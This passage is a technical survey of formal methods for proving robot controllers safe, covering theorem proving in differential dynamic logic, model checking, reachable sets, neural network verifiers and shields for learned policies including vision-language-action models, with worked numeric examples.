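Each requirement then becomes a statement about the motion during one round. If the differential equations have a simple solution, the prover can substitute it, as in the hand derivation. Otherwise it can use rates of change, as with barrier functions. Both methods leave a problem in arithmetic over the real numbers. An algorithm can settle any such problem about polynomials, but its running time may grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so proofs about large models often need human help.

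KeYmaera X is the main theorem prover for dL. A user guides it with *tactics*, small programs that carry out routine parts of a proof. Tactics cannot introduce errors, because a separate kernel checks every step. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) used KeYmaera X on part of an open-source driving system and described tactics that handle differential equations and real arithmetic automatically. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) derived rules for barrier functions within dL, but left implementing those rules in KeYmaera X to future work.

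### The proofs for ground robots

Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, an earlier version of the prover, to verify robots that steer. Their models follow the *dynamic window* algorithm, a common obstacle-avoidance method in which the robot repeatedly chooses a speed and a circular arc to drive along.

Steering could have made the proof much harder, since the robot may choose any of infinitely many arcs. Mitsch and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by proving that on any arc, the robot stays within a square around its previous position whose size depends only on how far it has driven. A robot with enough room to stop on a straight line therefore has enough room on every curve. Similarly, before the robot accelerates, the model applies the rule to an arbitrarily chosen obstacle. Because the proof must hold for every choice, it covers the nearest obstacle without identifying it.

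The square is often too cautious. Suppose a robot drives at 4 m/s around a circle 2 m in circumference and reacts once a second. It goes round twice between decisions and is never more than 0.64 m from where it began, but the straight-line rule reserves 4 m for the reaction time alone. Another theorem lets the robot use the obstacle's distance from the circle instead.

Other theorems allow for measurement errors. If the wheeled robot's estimate of its position may be wrong by 5 cm, it needs 0.4575 m of clearance, instead of 0.4075 m, before accelerating towards a fixed obstacle. If its speedometer reads 1 m/s but may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, it has to assume 1.1 m/s and needs 0.475 m. The proofs don't cover errors larger than these limits.

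For a robot that sees only what is in front of it, the paper defines *passive orientation safety*, which holds the robot responsible only for collisions with obstacles that were in view when it chose its arc. The robot must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see at that moment, since an obstacle might be just outside. If something hits the robot from behind, the theorem does not count this as the robot's failure.

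Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can be safe and still arrive on time. In the previous section's model, the robot could brake for ever and never arrive. They wrote a second model, in which the robot must accelerate whenever it can do so without overshooting, and proved that it reaches the waypoint before a deadline in every run. If the wheeled robot starts from rest 10 m from the goal area and approaches at 1 m/s, it will meet any deadline longer than 11.6 s, which allows 1 s to accelerate, 10 s to drive, 0.5 s to stop and 0.1 s to react. This model has no obstacles, so the guarantee would not hold if someone stood in the way.

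These theorems all assume that the limits on braking, acceleration, delay and obstacle speed are correct, and that the wheels roll without slipping sideways. They also depend on the starting state. The printed starting condition for the fixed-obstacle theorem requires the robot to be stationary but does not require it to be clear of the obstacle, so a robot parked against a wall meets the condition and violates the specification immediately. The invariant d > v²/2b excludes this case because it requires a positive distance at zero speed.

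### Neural controllers over unlimited time

None of these proofs includes a neural network. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that putting one directly into a hybrid program usually makes a proof over unlimited time infeasible. Other tools compute reachable sets for the network and the robot's motion together, but they accumulate so much approximation error that in practice their guarantees last for seconds at most. Checking the network alone is easier, but *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug dosing, points out that such a check cannot establish that the system the network controls stays safe over time.

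Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, verify a neural network controller in two steps. They begin with a *control envelope*, a set of rules that define which actions are permitted in each state without choosing among them, such as the wheeled robot's three choices. A theorem prover shows that any controller obeying the envelope preserves the invariant. A second program then checks the network against the envelope. For the wheeled robot, it would check whether the network outputs a forbidden acceleration at any distance and speed with d > v²/2b.

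This second question concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, not motion or time. If the answer is no, safety over unlimited time follows by induction. The robot starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, the network picks a permitted action, and the envelope's proof guarantees that the next state also satisfies the invariant, so the same argument applies to every later step.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car following another at constant speed. Their larger network, with four layers of 64 units, chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. The checker lists every region of inputs where the network fails, so they retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs in those regions. After two rounds of retraining, the network was safe everywhere except at very small distances, where an emergency brake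 could take over. Checking the retrained network took between 70 and 277 seconds, depending on the settings.

The paper compares this method with four tools that analyse the network and the car together. On 0.009% of the states, one tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no conclusion. The comparison favours the new method because people had already supplied the envelope and its proof, but they can reuse both for every retrained network.

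The paper states the car's invariant as p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², where p is the gap, v the relative speed and B the braking deceleration. This has the boundary problem described earlier, because when 2Bp equals v², full braking closes the gap to zero, which the specification p > 0 forbids. Changing ≥ to > fixes the problem.

Teuber and colleagues ran a harder test on networks that advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. They examined eight networks, one for each advisory the pilot might already be following, and assumed that the intruding aircraft flew level. They proved two of them safe, for pilots last advised "do not climb" or "do not descend", excluding the advisory that declares the conflict over. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failure each. In one case, the advice changed from climb to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds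 later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

They also trained a network to steer an airship in the wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of unlikely gusts. They report finding this problem only through verification.

The largest networks in these experiments had 270 units, whereas a vision-language-action model has billions of parameters. The networks' inputs were also quantities that appear in the invariant, such as distance and speed. Checking a policy that works from camera images in this way would also require a mathematical description of which images can occur at each distance and speed.

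## Checking every case by computer: model checking, reachable sets and neural networks

The proofs in the previous section depended on a person finding the right invariant. If a robot had only a few thousand states, a computer could check each one instead. Real robots have infinitely many, so verifiers have to check whole ranges of states at once, and the main difficulty is keeping those ranges narrow.

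### Model checking

A *model checker* is a program that explores every possible run of a finite model. The model lists the states, the starting states and the steps from one state to another.

Suppose the wheeled robot moves along a row of cells. Its state is its distance from the obstacle in cells and its speed, which is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it may raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and it then moves at the new speed. It starts four cells away at speed 1. Its policy is to brake whenever it is within two cells of the obstacle, and otherwise it may choose any of the three options.

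The specification becomes an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads a run one state at a time and detects violations. The automaton for "the robot never hits the obstacle" needs only two states, "no collision yet" and "collision". The automaton for "the robot stops within two steps of a warning light" must also count the steps since the light came on. Manganaris and colleagues note that every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, so engineers can write the formula and leave the translation to software.

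The model checker combines the model and the automaton into a *product*, in which each state pairs a state of the robot with a state of the automaton. It begins at the starting pair, follows every permitted step, records each new pair and continues from there. If it reaches a pair that contains "collision", the path to that pair is a counterexample. Here it finds one with three steps, written as (distance, speed):

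(4, 1) → (3, 1) → (1, 2) → (0, 1)

The robot holds its speed, accelerates when it is three cells away, and then brakes too late.

Suppose the engineer changes the policy so that the robot brakes within three cells of the obstacle. The search now finds only seven states: (4, 1), (4, 0), (3, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every step from these states leads to one of the seven, and none is a collision, so the robot never hits the obstacle however long it runs. The seven states form an inductive invariant, which the program found automatically.

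A counterexample to a liveness property must be an infinite run, so the model checker searches for a path into a loop. The revised policy lets the robot wait at (4, 0) forever, which violates the property "the robot eventually comes within two cells of the obstacle".

This method becomes impractical as models grow, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. If the model records distances up to 10 m in millimetres and speeds up to 2 m/s in centimetres per second, the wheeled robot has about 2 million states. Adding a person who moves along the same line, modelled at the same resolution, brings the total to about 4 trillion. A quadrotor with 12 state variables and 100 values for each would have 10²⁴ states, which would take a computer about 30 million years to check at a billion states a second.

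Many model checkers reduce this *state explosion* by using one formula to represent a large set of states, or by merging similar states. If a model merges all distances from 0.35 m to 0.45 m into "0.4 m", it must include every step the robot could take from anywhere in that range, or the check might miss a real collision.

### Reachable sets

A *reachable set* contains all the states a system can enter from given starting states under the allowed disturbances. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains it. The robot is safe if this larger set includes no unsafe state. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the robot may never enter the unsafe states in the set.

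Suppose the wheeled robot is between 0.5 and 0.6 m from the obstacle, drives at 0.9 to 1.0 m/s, and may choose any acceleration a from −2 to 1 m/s². After one period of 0.1 s, its distance and speed are

d − 0.1v − 0.005a and v + 0.1a

The smallest possible distance is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.395 m, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.52 m. The speed lies between 0.7 and 1.1 m/s. These ranges form a box that includes some impossible states. For example, the box contains 0.395 m at 0.7 m/s, but to get that close the robot must have accelerated from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s.

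To cover later periods, the verifier repeats the calculation from the new box. This can add more and more states that the robot can't reach, particularly when the robot's action depends on its state. Suppose the policy is a = 4(d − v), with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. The robot slows as it approaches the obstacle and never touches it.

From the same starting states, a simple verifier would calculate that the acceleration is between −2 and −1.2 m/s². It would then add 0.1 s of this acceleration to the range of speeds. This pairs the highest speed with the gentlest braking, even though the policy brakes harder at higher speeds. The next period starts from the enlarged box, so the error grows:

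| Time (s) | Actual distances (m) | Computed distances (m) | Actual speeds (m/s) | Computed speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 to 0.600 | 0.500 to 0.600 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.410 to 0.516 | 0.406 to 0.520 | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.280 to 0.380 | 0.242 to 0.418 | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.162 to 0.240 | −0.025 to 0.393 | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0 to 1.03 |

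After 0.6 s the verifier can no longer rule out a collision, although every real run is at least 16 cm from the obstacle and slowing down.

Practical tools replace boxes with more elaborate shapes that record how speed, distance and acceleration depend on one another. They may also split the starting states into smaller sets and follow each separately. These techniques slow the growth of the error but don't always stop it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to verify a neural network that steers one spacecraft towards another for 40 s. The simulated runs looked stable, but the set computed by CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, "explodes over time", and the tool reached no conclusion. CORA had also failed on the same problem a year earlier (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

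This is why guarantees from reachable sets often last only seconds. A reachable-set computation can prove safety forever if the computed set at some moment fits inside the set of starting states, because every later run then stays within states the verifier has already covered. This never happens if the error grows faster than the robot settles.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds all the states from which the best possible policy could still keep the robot safe. An engineer can use it to tell whether failure is unavoidable from the robot's current state or whether a better policy could prevent it.

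The method gives each state a value V. For the wheeled robot, V is the smallest distance it will ever be from the obstacle if it acts as well as possible under the worst possible disturbances. Some policy avoids the obstacle if and only if V is positive.

Without disturbances, the robot's best action in an emergency is to brake fully, so V is the margin from the previous section, d − v²/2b. In general, V has to satisfy an equation, which for this robot is

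min( d − V, max dV/dt ) = 0

where the maximum is over the accelerations the robot can choose. With disturbances, the equation uses the lowest rate of change they can cause for each acceleration. The equation means that V never exceeds the current distance and that no action can increase V. It also means that either the current distance is already the smallest that will occur, or the best action keeps V constant.

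The margin passes this test. It never exceeds d. Its rate of change, −v(1 + a/b), is never positive and is zero under full braking. In the inevitable collision state described earlier, 0.2 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s, V is −0.05 m.

The set where V is positive is the largest set of states that the robot can be sure of staying in without a collision. An engineer who guesses a barrier function may get a smaller set, which would make the robot brake unnecessarily.

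For most robots, V has no simple formula, so programs approximate it at points on a grid. This brings back the state explosion. With 100 values per variable, four state variables require 100 million grid points, and six require a trillion. Researchers therefore also train neural networks to approximate V, but they then have to verify the networks.

### Verifying a neural network

A *neural network verifier* determines whether an allowed input can produce a forbidden output. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the question as

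∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

which means "there is an input x that satisfies P and for which the output of the network N satisfies Q". P describes the allowed inputs and Q the forbidden outputs. For the wheeled robot, P might cover every distance from 0.3 to 0.35 m at 1 m/s, and Q every acceleration above zero. If the verifier shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. It may also run out of time.

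In many networks, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest way to bound the network's output is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates each unit's range from the ranges of its inputs, as the box calculation did for the robot's motion.

A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for an input x between 0 and 1 always outputs 0. But interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and does not account for the two being equal, so it bounds the output by [−1, 1]. If the verifier splits the input into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], it gets [−0.5, 0.5] for each half. With 100 equal pieces, the range shrinks to [−0.01, 0.01]. Splitting works for one input, but 100 pieces for each of five inputs would make 10 billion boxes.

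*Bound propagation* keeps more information by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the verifier calculates x − x = 0 and needs no splitting. When x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU has a bend at zero, so no single line describes it. The verifier encloses it between two lines instead:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one shows that the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 this bound can be as large as 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5 it is 0.5 for every x. To do better, the verifier can split the problem at the bend. ReLU(x) is x on one side and 0 on the other, so the output is exactly 0 in both cases and the proof is complete.

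The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines these steps on graphics processors. It adjusts slopes such as α to tighten the bounds and splits cases when the bounds are still too loose, a strategy called *branch and bound*.

A verifier built on an SMT solver, like those that check barrier functions, searches through the two cases for each ReLU unit, which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, the network is linear, which makes it easy to check whether a forbidden output is possible. If a few of the choices already contradict one another, the solver records that combination and never tries it again. NeuralSAT, another current verifier, combines this kind of search with bounds on the units.

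Both approaches may have to consider very many cases. If the inputs leave 100 units undecided, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but a method that was fast for every network could also be used to solve thousands of other search problems quickly, and computer scientists believe those problems are hard.

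One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 3-SAT problems into networks with one hidden layer. Each input stands for one of the true-or-false values. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and another rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding a forbidden output therefore solves the original problem.

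NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four verifiers solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables. A verifier's running time is difficult to predict from the network's size alone.

### One output or a whole run

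Suppose a verifier proves that the wheeled robot's network never speeds the robot up when it is moving at 1 m/s and is between 0.3 and 0.35 m from the obstacle. A network that holds the speed at 1 m/s satisfies this property, but the robot hits the obstacle about a third of a second later. The property covers only a single network output, while safety depends on the whole run, in which each action affects the next observation.

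An engineer can connect the two by choosing a single-output property that preserves an invariant. Teuber and colleagues did this with their control envelope. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a related approach, combining the policy, a model of the motion and a learned safety certificate in one large network. The verifier checks two of the requirements for an inductive invariant, that it excludes unsafe states and that every step preserves it. The tasks have two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 questions, proving six of the certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six.

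When no invariant is known, the verifier can compute reachable sets for the network and the robot together. It bounds the network's possible actions, calculates where they could take the robot, and feeds those states back into the network. The ARCH-COMP competition tests this approach. In 2026, CORA took 33 s to prove that a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches its target altitude within 5 s. The quadrotor's network had three layers of 64 units.

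Starting conditions and training greatly affect whether a controller can be verified and how long it takes. CORA could verify a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after its developers shrank the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of the original, which left less than 3% of the starting states by volume. For a simple robot driving around an obstacle, CORA took 412 s to verify a controller trained in the usual way, on single states, and 2.3 s to verify one of the same size trained on sets of nearby states.

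Verifying a network that works from camera images also requires someone to specify which images are possible. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, does this by placing an image-generating network in front of the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 questions about it. The results cover only images that the generator can produce, and only single outputs of the controller, not whole taxiing runs.

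### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The competition grew to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

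α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks show how little the number of parameters says about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | certifying controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| MetaRoom | recognising objects in a room | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
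| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | classifying small images with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Verifiers have improved considerably on the ACAS Xu questions. Ladner and colleagues report that the original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 s for each question, and three tools answered all of them.

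The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but the checks on it cover small changes to particular photographs. Some allow only a single pixel to change. The MetaRoom checks cover movements of a robot's camera, over ranges as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that a network still recognises a chair after such a movement doesn't cover what happens when the robot drives across the room.

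Transformers, the type of network behind language models and vision-language-action models, are harder to verify because their units multiply quantities together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The networks in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly, and their developers simplified them to make verification easier. The benchmark's 200 questions allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of them unsettled. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not reveal incorrect proofs.

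A typical vision-language-action model has 3 to 7 billion parameters, which makes it 22 to 51 times as large as VGGNet16 and about 40,000 to 90,000 times as large as the larger ViT network. The gap is similar for controllers checked over whole runs. The spacecraft controller that CORA failed to verify has two layers of 256 units, or roughly 68,000 parameters, and its input is four numbers rather than camera images and instructions. The ARCH-COMP problems last 0.4 to 40 seconds, while a household robot may operate for hours.

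Corsi and colleagues work around this gap with a system called FEARL. It leaves the large model unverified and gives the final choice of action to a network that a verifier can check, with two layers of 32 units.

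## Shields: proving the safety of a robot whose learned policy is not verified

Any policy that takes only permitted actions preserves the invariant, and the braking proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses among them. An engineer can therefore leave the wheeled robot's policy unverified, even if it is a network with 7 billion parameters, and place a small component called a *shield* between the policy and the motors. The shield lets only permitted actions through, so the proof covers the shield combined with any policy.

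A shield can also protect the robot during training. An ordinary reinforcement learner may hit the obstacle many times before learning to avoid it, but a shielded learner can try only actions that the proof covers.

### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield needs a *safety function* φ(s, a), which is 1 if a verifier has shown that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. It may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of using it:

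- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses.
- *Replacement* lets the policy choose, and swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as a prepared emergency action or a random choice from the safe ones.
- *Projection* also lets the policy choose, but swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one.

Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.40 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s, and its policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². This requires more than 0.4075 m, so the shield has to intervene. An acceleration a is safe if

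0.40 > 0.25 + (a/2 + 1)(0.005a + 0.1)

which holds from −2 m/s² up to about 0.87 m/s². A masked policy would have to choose from this range. The table shows what the other options lead to after 0.1 s, where the margin is again the space left over if the robot brakes fully from then on.

| Shield | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2950 | 1.100 | −0.0075 |
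| Replacement by full braking | −2 | 0.3100 | 0.800 | 0.1500 |
| Projection | 0.87 | 0.2957 | 1.087 | 0.0003 |

Projection stays close to the policy's choice but uses up almost all of the margin, so the robot must then brake fully until it stops. Replacement leaves enough margin for the policy to accelerate again at the next step, which may make the robot lurch.

Masking is easy when the robot has a few separate actions to choose from, because the shield can check each one, but it is harder when actions vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues' version for continuous actions requires the safe range to be centred on the midpoint of the full range, which is −0.5 m/s² for the wheeled robot. At 0.30 m the robot has to brake at 0.95 m/s² or more, so no safe range can have that midpoint.

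### The barrier-function filter

The most common form of projection uses a barrier function h. At each step, the shield solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

where u_policy is the policy's action and u is the action the robot carries out. If the policy's action already meets the condition, the shield leaves it unchanged. In many robots' equations of motion, the action appears only as a linear term. The condition is then a linear inequality in u, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, a type that computers solve quickly.

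For the wheeled robot, with h = d − v²/2b, the solution is whichever is smaller, the policy's acceleration or

b(αh/v − 1)

At 0.40 m and 1 m/s, h is 0.15 m. With α = 2 per second, the acceleration limit is −1.4 m/s², so the shield makes the robot brake fairly hard. With α = 10 per second, the limit is 1 m/s², so the shield lets the policy accelerate the robot. With 0.1 s between decisions, that acceleration leads to the collision described earlier, so an engineer must either choose α small enough for the real delay or build the delay into the condition.

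### Why a shield always needs a safe fallback

Suppose a shield checked only that the robot would not collide in the next 0.1 s. Starting 0.40 m away, the robot could accelerate for three consecutive steps, which would leave it 0.055 m away, moving at 1.3 m/s. Even under full braking, it would travel 0.12 m in the next step, so the shield would have no safe action left.

A shield must therefore permit an action only if every state it could lead to also has a permitted action. Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that, under this rule, a robot that starts with a permitted action will always have one. The wheeled robot's fallback is full braking, which keeps d > v²/2b true whenever it already holds.

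For finite models, a program can find the states that have a fallback by working backwards from the unsafe states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The program marks the unsafe states as dangerous, then adds every state from which the surroundings can force the robot into a dangerous state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the earlier model with cells, a robot one cell from the obstacle at speed 2 is in a dangerous state, because it can slow only to speed 1 and will still hit the obstacle.

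Another method keeps a complete escape plan ready. Before permitting an action, the shield looks for a sequence of actions that begins with that one and ends in a state where the robot can remain safe forever. For the wheeled robot, this might be "accelerate for 0.1 s, then brake to a standstill". If the shield finds no new plan at the next step, the robot carries out the rest of the old one.

Moving obstacles make it harder for a predictive shield to guarantee safety, because a place where the robot could safely stop a second ago may no longer be safe. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee in that case.

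When no action is completely safe, the shield designed by Könighofer and colleagues permits any action after which the robot could still keep the risk over the next few steps below a limit. This rule doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. In their example, a robot takes four steps and can choose an action with a 10% chance of disaster at each one. The specification allows a total risk of 10%, but the shield permits the risky action every time because the robot could act safely from then on. A policy that takes it all four times has a 34% chance of disaster.

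### Monitors derived from proofs

A shield's proof applies only while the robot behaves as the model describes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) checks this while the robot is running. It uses ModelPlex, which turns a verified dL model into formulas the robot can evaluate at each step and produces a proof that the formulas are correct.

The *controller monitor* takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns true if the model permits the action. It can serve as a shield's safety function. The *model monitor* takes the previous state, the action and the current state, and returns true only if the model's equations of motion could have produced that change.

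Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.305 m from the obstacle at 1.1 m/s and brakes fully, but a wet floor halves its deceleration. The model predicts a speed of 0.9 m/s after one step of 0.1 s. The actual speed is 1.0 m/s, so the model monitor returns false, but too late to prevent a collision. The robot is now 0.20 m from the obstacle and needs 0.5 m to stop on this floor, so it will hit the obstacle at about 0.77 m/s.

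Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm, *justified speculative control*, uses both monitors. While observations agree with the model, the robot chooses only among actions that the controller monitor permits. When an observation contradicts the model, the robot may choose any action.

The shield removes its restrictions when the surroundings contradict the model, because the proof then gives no grounds for preferring the permitted actions. If a car's wheels lock on ice, for example, releasing the brakes may be the only way to steer. But the safety theorem covers only surroundings that match the model, so it guarantees nothing about what the robot does after a contradiction.

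They tested the algorithm against ordinary reinforcement learning on a simulated car that follows another, using 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of these states and the monitored policy from none. However, the monitored car fell so far behind that it lost the leading car in 12,375 cases, and it followed properly in only the other 473. The results show more than five times as many cases of falling behind with monitoring as with ordinary learning, although the paper states that monitoring led to fewer.

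In a second experiment, the simulator sometimes moved the cars closer together, which the model did not allow for. When this happened 5% of the time, between 3 and 7 starting states led to crashes under the monitored policies. A variant of the algorithm rewards the learner for returning to situations the model describes. It made little difference at 5%, but it reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when the simulator moved the cars closer half the time.

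### FEARL

FEARL, mentioned at the end of the previous section, is designed to verify as much as possible in advance and use a shield for the rest. Corsi and colleagues split the policy into two networks. A large *controller* takes camera images and the instruction, and outputs between 12 and 128 numbers, each from −1 to 1. A small *safety module* combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors, such as laser distance measurements, and chooses the action.

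The safety rules refer only to the simple sensors. One rule forbids an indoor robot from turning left or driving forward when the three leftmost laser rays all measure less than 0.2 m. The verifier checks each rule against every list of numbers the controller could output, so the rule should hold even if the large network completely misinterprets the scene.

The verifier divides the safety module's possible inputs into regions and certifies those in which it finds no violation. While running, the robot carries out actions unchanged when the input is in a certified region. In other regions, a shield checks each action and replaces any that break a rule.

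| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Runs with violations, without → with shield | Successful runs, without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 1.13% |
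| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 0.74% |

Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The shield prevented every violation, and in three of the tasks it had little effect on success. With the vision-language-action model, it replaced only about one action in 90 and prevented violations in about 3 runs out of 100, but it reduced the success rate by almost 12 percentage points.

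Corsi and colleagues also ran the system on a physical wheeled robot in a small indoor arena. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot had no collisions. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8% of runs, which corresponds to 5 out of 18. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield.

### How much FEARL guarantees

FEARL bases its certificates on tests of 3,500 randomly sampled points in each region. Corsi and colleagues aim for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs are unsafe. If the indoor robot with the custom controller encountered all inputs equally often, this would allow violations in up to 0.4% of its steps, or about two in a run of 500. Real robots encounter some inputs far more often than others, so the violation rate could be higher.

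*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, avoided this problem by rechecking each sampled region with Marabou, a sound verifier. FEARL relies on sampling alone. For the physical robot, its developers reduced the number of points to 100 but still report 97.6% confidence in the 0.5% limit. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a region with 0.5% unsafe inputs would pass 100 random tests about 61% of the time.

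The certified shares are also less informative than they look. As printed, each indoor rule applies only when two or three neighbouring rays all measure less than 0.2 m. With 11 rays that can each measure up to 3 m, less than 1% of possible readings meet this condition. For the rest, no action could break a rule, so even an untrained network would comply.

The most important limitation is that the rules concern single actions. Teuber and colleagues proved that a controller obeying their envelope never crashes, but FEARL has no such proof. If the wheeled robot followed FEARL's rules, it could drive at 1 m/s until it was 0.2 m from the obstacle, where it would need 0.25 m to stop. FEARL's indoor robot travels at only 0.25 m/s, so the threshold is more reasonable there, but the rules still leave gaps:

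- At a distance of 0.2 m the rays are about 6 cm apart. A chair leg narrow enough to touch only one ray triggers no rule.
- If there are obstacles within 0.2 m on both the left and the right, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward. The robot has no other actions, so the shield has no safe fallback.
- If a laser ray returns no reading, the physical robot's software records the maximum distance of 3 m. A surface that doesn't reflect the laser may therefore look like open space.

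The physical experiment is good evidence that the shield helps. If the shield had no effect, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time. But 18 shielded runs without a collision are weak evidence that the shield prevents every collision. A robot that collided in 15% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 without one, so the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence.

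### Filters for vision-language-action models

FEARL has to train a policy around its safety module, whereas *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) adds a barrier-function filter to a finished vision-language-action model. Its system, AEGIS, uses a second AI model to name the object in the scene that the robot arm is most likely to hit. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its surface. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper. The barrier function h is based on the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the filter chooses the action that keeps them apart while staying closest to the one proposed by the vision-language-action model.

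Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with the model π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles in the way. AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the model controlled only the gripper's position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it also controlled the gripper's rotation. The robot also completed more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked obstacles into the objects it needed.

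The paper includes a theorem that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, yet between 22% and 31% of the runs had a collision. The theorem assumes that the software has identified the right object and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper. But the software sometimes chose the wrong object or got its position wrong. It also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre before fitting the ellipsoid, so part of the object may stick out of it. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

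*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the filter to the wrist and forearm and tracks obstacles as they move. In simulation, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of runs. In physical tests, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If no action satisfies all the barrier conditions, the system has no safe fallback and carries out the model's original action. The paper therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

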